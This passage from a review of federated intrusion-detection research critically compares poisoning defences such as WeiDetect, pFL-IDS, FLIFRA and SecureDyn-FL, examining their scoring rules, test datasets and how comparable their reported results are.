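Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, developed a defence that scores clients on the server's own validation data. In each round:

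1. A random selection of clients trains the current model and returns the results.
2. The server tests every returned model on the validation data and records its F1, V.
3. The server fits a Weibull distribution to these scores by choosing the scale λ and shape k that make them most probable.
4. For each client, it calculates F(V) = 1 − e^(−(V/λ)^k), the probability that a score drawn from this distribution is no higher than V.
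5. It keeps a fixed number of clients with the highest F(V) and averages their models with equal weight.

The Weibull distribution, a curve engineers often use to model failure times, doesn't affect which clients the server keeps here, because F(V) always rises with V. With λ = 0.9 and k = 20, F1 scores of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.93 become 0.01, 0.63 and 0.85, so their order stays the same. The server could skip steps 3 and 4 and keep the clients with the highest F1.

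Because the server keeps a fixed number of clients, it also excludes some when nobody is attacking. Sameera K. M. and colleagues assume that at most a third of the clients are malicious, citing research in which plain averaging stopped working beyond that share. The paper does not report how many clients the server keeps. If it kept 14 of 20 to allow for a malicious third, it would exclude six in every round. Only three of the 20 clients in the experiments were malicious, so at least three of those six would be honest.

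The team tested the defence on 1,349,931 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, divided with α = 0.4. These flows cover eight attack classes and no benign traffic, so the experiment measures how well a model distinguishes between attack classes, but not how many attacks it would pass as benign or how many false alarms it would raise.

The malicious clients either edited the features of the targeted attack records directly, without sending packets, or flipped the records' labels. The table below gives F1 when the clients targeted one class. FLAME is a defence that groups similar client updates and limits their size.

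| Attack | Share poisoned | Krum | Median | FLAME | WeiDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered features | 10% | 92.7% | 87.6% | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| Altered features | 50% | 92.6% | 87.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Flipped labels | 10% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Flipped labels | 50% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

(The altered features come from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every feature slightly in the direction that increases the model's error.)

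WeiDetect's abstract reports F1 gains of 1 to 14%, but the largest come from a second dataset whose classes are types of Tor and VPN traffic instead of attacks. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, plain averaging scored about 91.8% with altered features, about 1.5 points below WeiDetect. WeiDetect had the highest F1 in seven of the 15 tests with altered features and one targeted class, and in three of those seven it led by 0.001 points.

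Recall on the targeted class is much stronger evidence for the defence. With flipped labels, WeiDetect's recall on that class stayed above 91% at every poisoning rate. Krum's fell from about 86% to about 14% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 50%, while its F1 fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. When the attackers flipped the labels of three classes, WeiDetect's recall on those classes was about 75%.

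It is unclear how much of WeiDetect's advantage comes from excluding attackers. Its F1 of 95.9% under label flipping is higher than the 94.2% that plain averaging reached with no attack. Dropping the weakest clients may improve the model even when they are honest, but the study did not test WeiDetect without an attack. It did not test the median without one either, so skewed data alone might explain the median's low scores.

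### Three more defences for uneven data

Thein and colleagues' defence, pFL-IDS, changes both the clients' training and the server's aggregation. During training, each client adds the logarithm of a class's local share to that class's score. A site with 99% benign traffic adds −0.01 to the benign score and −4.6 to the attack score. Because these adjustments already account for how rare attacks are at that site, training is less likely to lower the model's own attack scores. This counteracts the client drift described in the previous section.

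The pFL-IDS server first averages all the clients' models. It treats the clients most similar to this average as suspects, assuming that a successful attack would have pulled the average towards the attackers. It then compares every client with the centre of the remaining clients. The assumption is doubtful when 70% of the clients are honest, because the honest clients could easily have more influence on the average than the attackers. The paper's text and algorithm also use opposite signs when combining the two similarity scores, so it is unclear which clients the server would keep.

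pFL-IDS had an accuracy above 98% in every test where half of the clients had no attack examples, with or without malicious clients. Without malicious clients, it reached 98.7%, while the robust rules lost about 20 points. With 40% malicious clients, it failed when those clients all sent the same fixed numbers.

In *FLIFRA*, Anley, Genovese and colleagues filter data at the clients and weigh updates at the server. Each client removes its most unusual records with an isolation forest, which looks for records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. A malicious client can skip this step, and an honest one might discard its only examples of a rare attack.

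The FLIFRA server then takes the median of the updates and measures each client's distance d from it:

score = 1 − d / (largest distance of any client)

The client farthest from the median always scores 0, whether or not it is malicious. In the five-client example, the university scores 0 and every other client scores at least 0.95. The server uses these scores to update each client's reputation gradually over the rounds, and it ignores clients whose reputation is below a threshold. If each new reputation is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the new score, the university's reputation falls from 1 to 0.35 after ten rounds of scoring 0.

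Anley and colleagues also retested WeiDetect on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this time with benign traffic included. When 10% of clients were malicious, WeiDetect's F1 was 93.0%, compared with 94.0% for plain averaging. When 40% were malicious, WeiDetect scored 92.5% and plain averaging 85.7%. This pattern would be expected if WeiDetect excludes useful clients when there are few attackers.

*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) adds encryption so the server cannot reconstruct a client's data from its update. A trusted auditor groups the clients' updates, measures each one's distance from the centre of its group, and checks whether that distance changes suddenly between rounds. It accepts updates that pass all its thresholds, gives less weight to those that deviate moderately, and rejects those that deviate by a large amount. An honest client that encounters a new attack could fail the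 check for sudden changes, because its update would also change suddenly.

The table summarises the tests of these three defences with malicious clients present:

| | pFL-IDS | FLIFRA | SecureDyn-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | N-BaIoT, benign or attack | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, eight classes; also BoT-IoT and UNSW-NB15 | N-BaIoT, benign or attack; also ToN_IoT |
| Skew | α = 0.1, or half of the clients without attacks | Dirichlet; α = 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in a separate test | α = 0.1, or half of the clients without attacks |
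| Attack | flipped labels, reversed or identical updates | poisoned data, exact method not stated | flipped labels, reversed or identical updates |
| Malicious clients | 30% of 20 | 10 to 40% of at least 100 | up to 50% of 20; share not stated for the results below |
| Metric | accuracy | F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | accuracy on N-BaIoT |
| Result | 95.1 to 99.2% | 98.1% at 10% malicious, 94.9% at 40% | 96.0 to 99.0% |
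| Plain averaging | 47.1 to 98.6% | 94.0% at 10% malicious, 85.7% at 40% | 45.1 to 98.6% |

Shares of 30 to 50% are plausible at most in a federation of a few organisations, as the section on poisoning routes explained.

### Where the trusted data comes from

WeiDetect, FLTrust and the check that Muallem and colleagues propose all need validation data with correct labels. Collecting it may be difficult when the sites do not share their traffic. The data must also represent the benign traffic of every site, or a factory with unusual but harmless devices could look like an attacker.

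Sameera K. M. and colleagues build their validation set from flows that a model already classifies correctly with more than 90% confidence. This favours easy flows and common attacks. An attack that appears in only one site's data is unlikely to be included, so the site gets no credit for recognising it. WeiDetect also needed at least 90% of its validation data to outperform the alternatives on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

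A random sample could still miss rare attacks. A random 0.1% sample of the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tables has only an 8% chance of including any of the 87 SQL injection flows, and a 1% sample has a 58% chance.

Even if the validation set contains every attack type, a single overall score can lead the server to exclude the wrong client. In a validation set of 10,000 flows, including 1,000 floods and 10 web attacks, an honest site that has never seen a flood might miss all 1,000 floods and have an accuracy of 90%. A malicious site that has relabelled only web attacks misses 10 flows and has an accuracy of 99.9%, so ranking by accuracy removes the honest site first. Scoring each attack type separately would show that the malicious site misses web attacks, but many honest sites that had never seen a web attack would miss them too.

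### Attackers who adapt and honest clients who are excluded

An attacker who knows the defence can try to stay within its limits. The attacker could try to pass a validation check by flipping few enough labels to still rank slightly above the weakest honest client. If the defence uses a distance rule, several malicious clients could send similar updates so that none looks isolated. The tests of pFL-IDS, FLIFRA and WeiDetect do not include attackers who tune their poisoning in this way. Soomro and colleagues explicitly leave out colluding clients and sophisticated adaptive attacks, although they describe their auditor as able to catch adaptive poisoning.

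The studies also report little about how many honest clients their defences exclude. *AntiFLipper* reports no false accusations in the moderately skewed image test described above. Anley and colleagues give false alarm rates below 3% for their data filter but do not report how many honest clients lost their influence at the server. Soomro and colleagues assess how well the auditor separates malicious from honest clients on KDDCup, a 1999 dataset, rather than on the datasets used for their main results.

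Such a count would not be enough on its own. In the five-client example, the trimmed mean with β = 1 removes the smallest and largest of the five changes to each weight. Removing the largest change to the login weight discards everything the federation could have learned about password guessing, while removing the smallest loses almost nothing. A study of a robust rule should therefore also report recall on attacks that only one honest client has seen. None of the papers proposing the four network defences reports this measurement.

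### Which results can be compared

Comparisons within one study are the most reliable, since every method is tested with the same data, partition and attack. Thein and colleagues' results are the most informative of this kind because they include unattacked runs for every rule and partition, so readers can separate the harm caused by the attackers from that caused by the defence.

Comparing scores between studies is much riskier. Sameera K. M. et al. and Anley et al. both used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but only one set of flows contains benign traffic. BRFID's joined forests cannot be ranked against defences for averaged neural networks either. None of these studies describes holding out whole attack campaigns, so leakage may have raised all the scores.

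Thein and colleagues' test of pFL-IDS and Soomro and colleagues' test of SecureDyn-FL produced very different accuracies for the same two methods, although both used the same 170,000-record version of N-BaIoT, 20 clients, the same network and nearly the same partitions. When half of the clients had no attack records and no client was malicious, the trimmed mean's accuracy was 78.1% in Thein and colleagues' test and 97.5% in Soomro and colleagues'. FL-Defender's was 52.9% and 98.0%.

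Soomro and colleagues' results for that partition also closely match, without explanation, Thein and colleagues' results for a different partition, α = 0.1. The later paper gives 30 accuracy figures for competing methods, covering five methods with no attack and under five attacks, and all 30 are within 1.4 points of the figures in the same positions in the earlier paper's table. Three of the five methods differ, however, with the median, trimmed mean and multi-Krum columns in the earlier table corresponding to trimmed mean, ShieldFL and FLTrust in the later one. Different methods on differently divided data would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so the later figures are not reliable evidence of how FLTrust or ShieldFL performs.

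Soomro and colleagues also plot the accuracy of SecureDyn-FL against that of other federated detectors during training. The caption of the N-BaIoT plot describes the curves as synthetic and based on reported final accuracies, so they cannot show which detector learns faster.

Better comparisons would require several teams to run the same defences on one shared partition, with and without malicious clients. Lavaur and colleagues provide a methodology and tools for extending their label-flipping experiments to other models and datasets, so that researchers can compare existing and future countermeasures.
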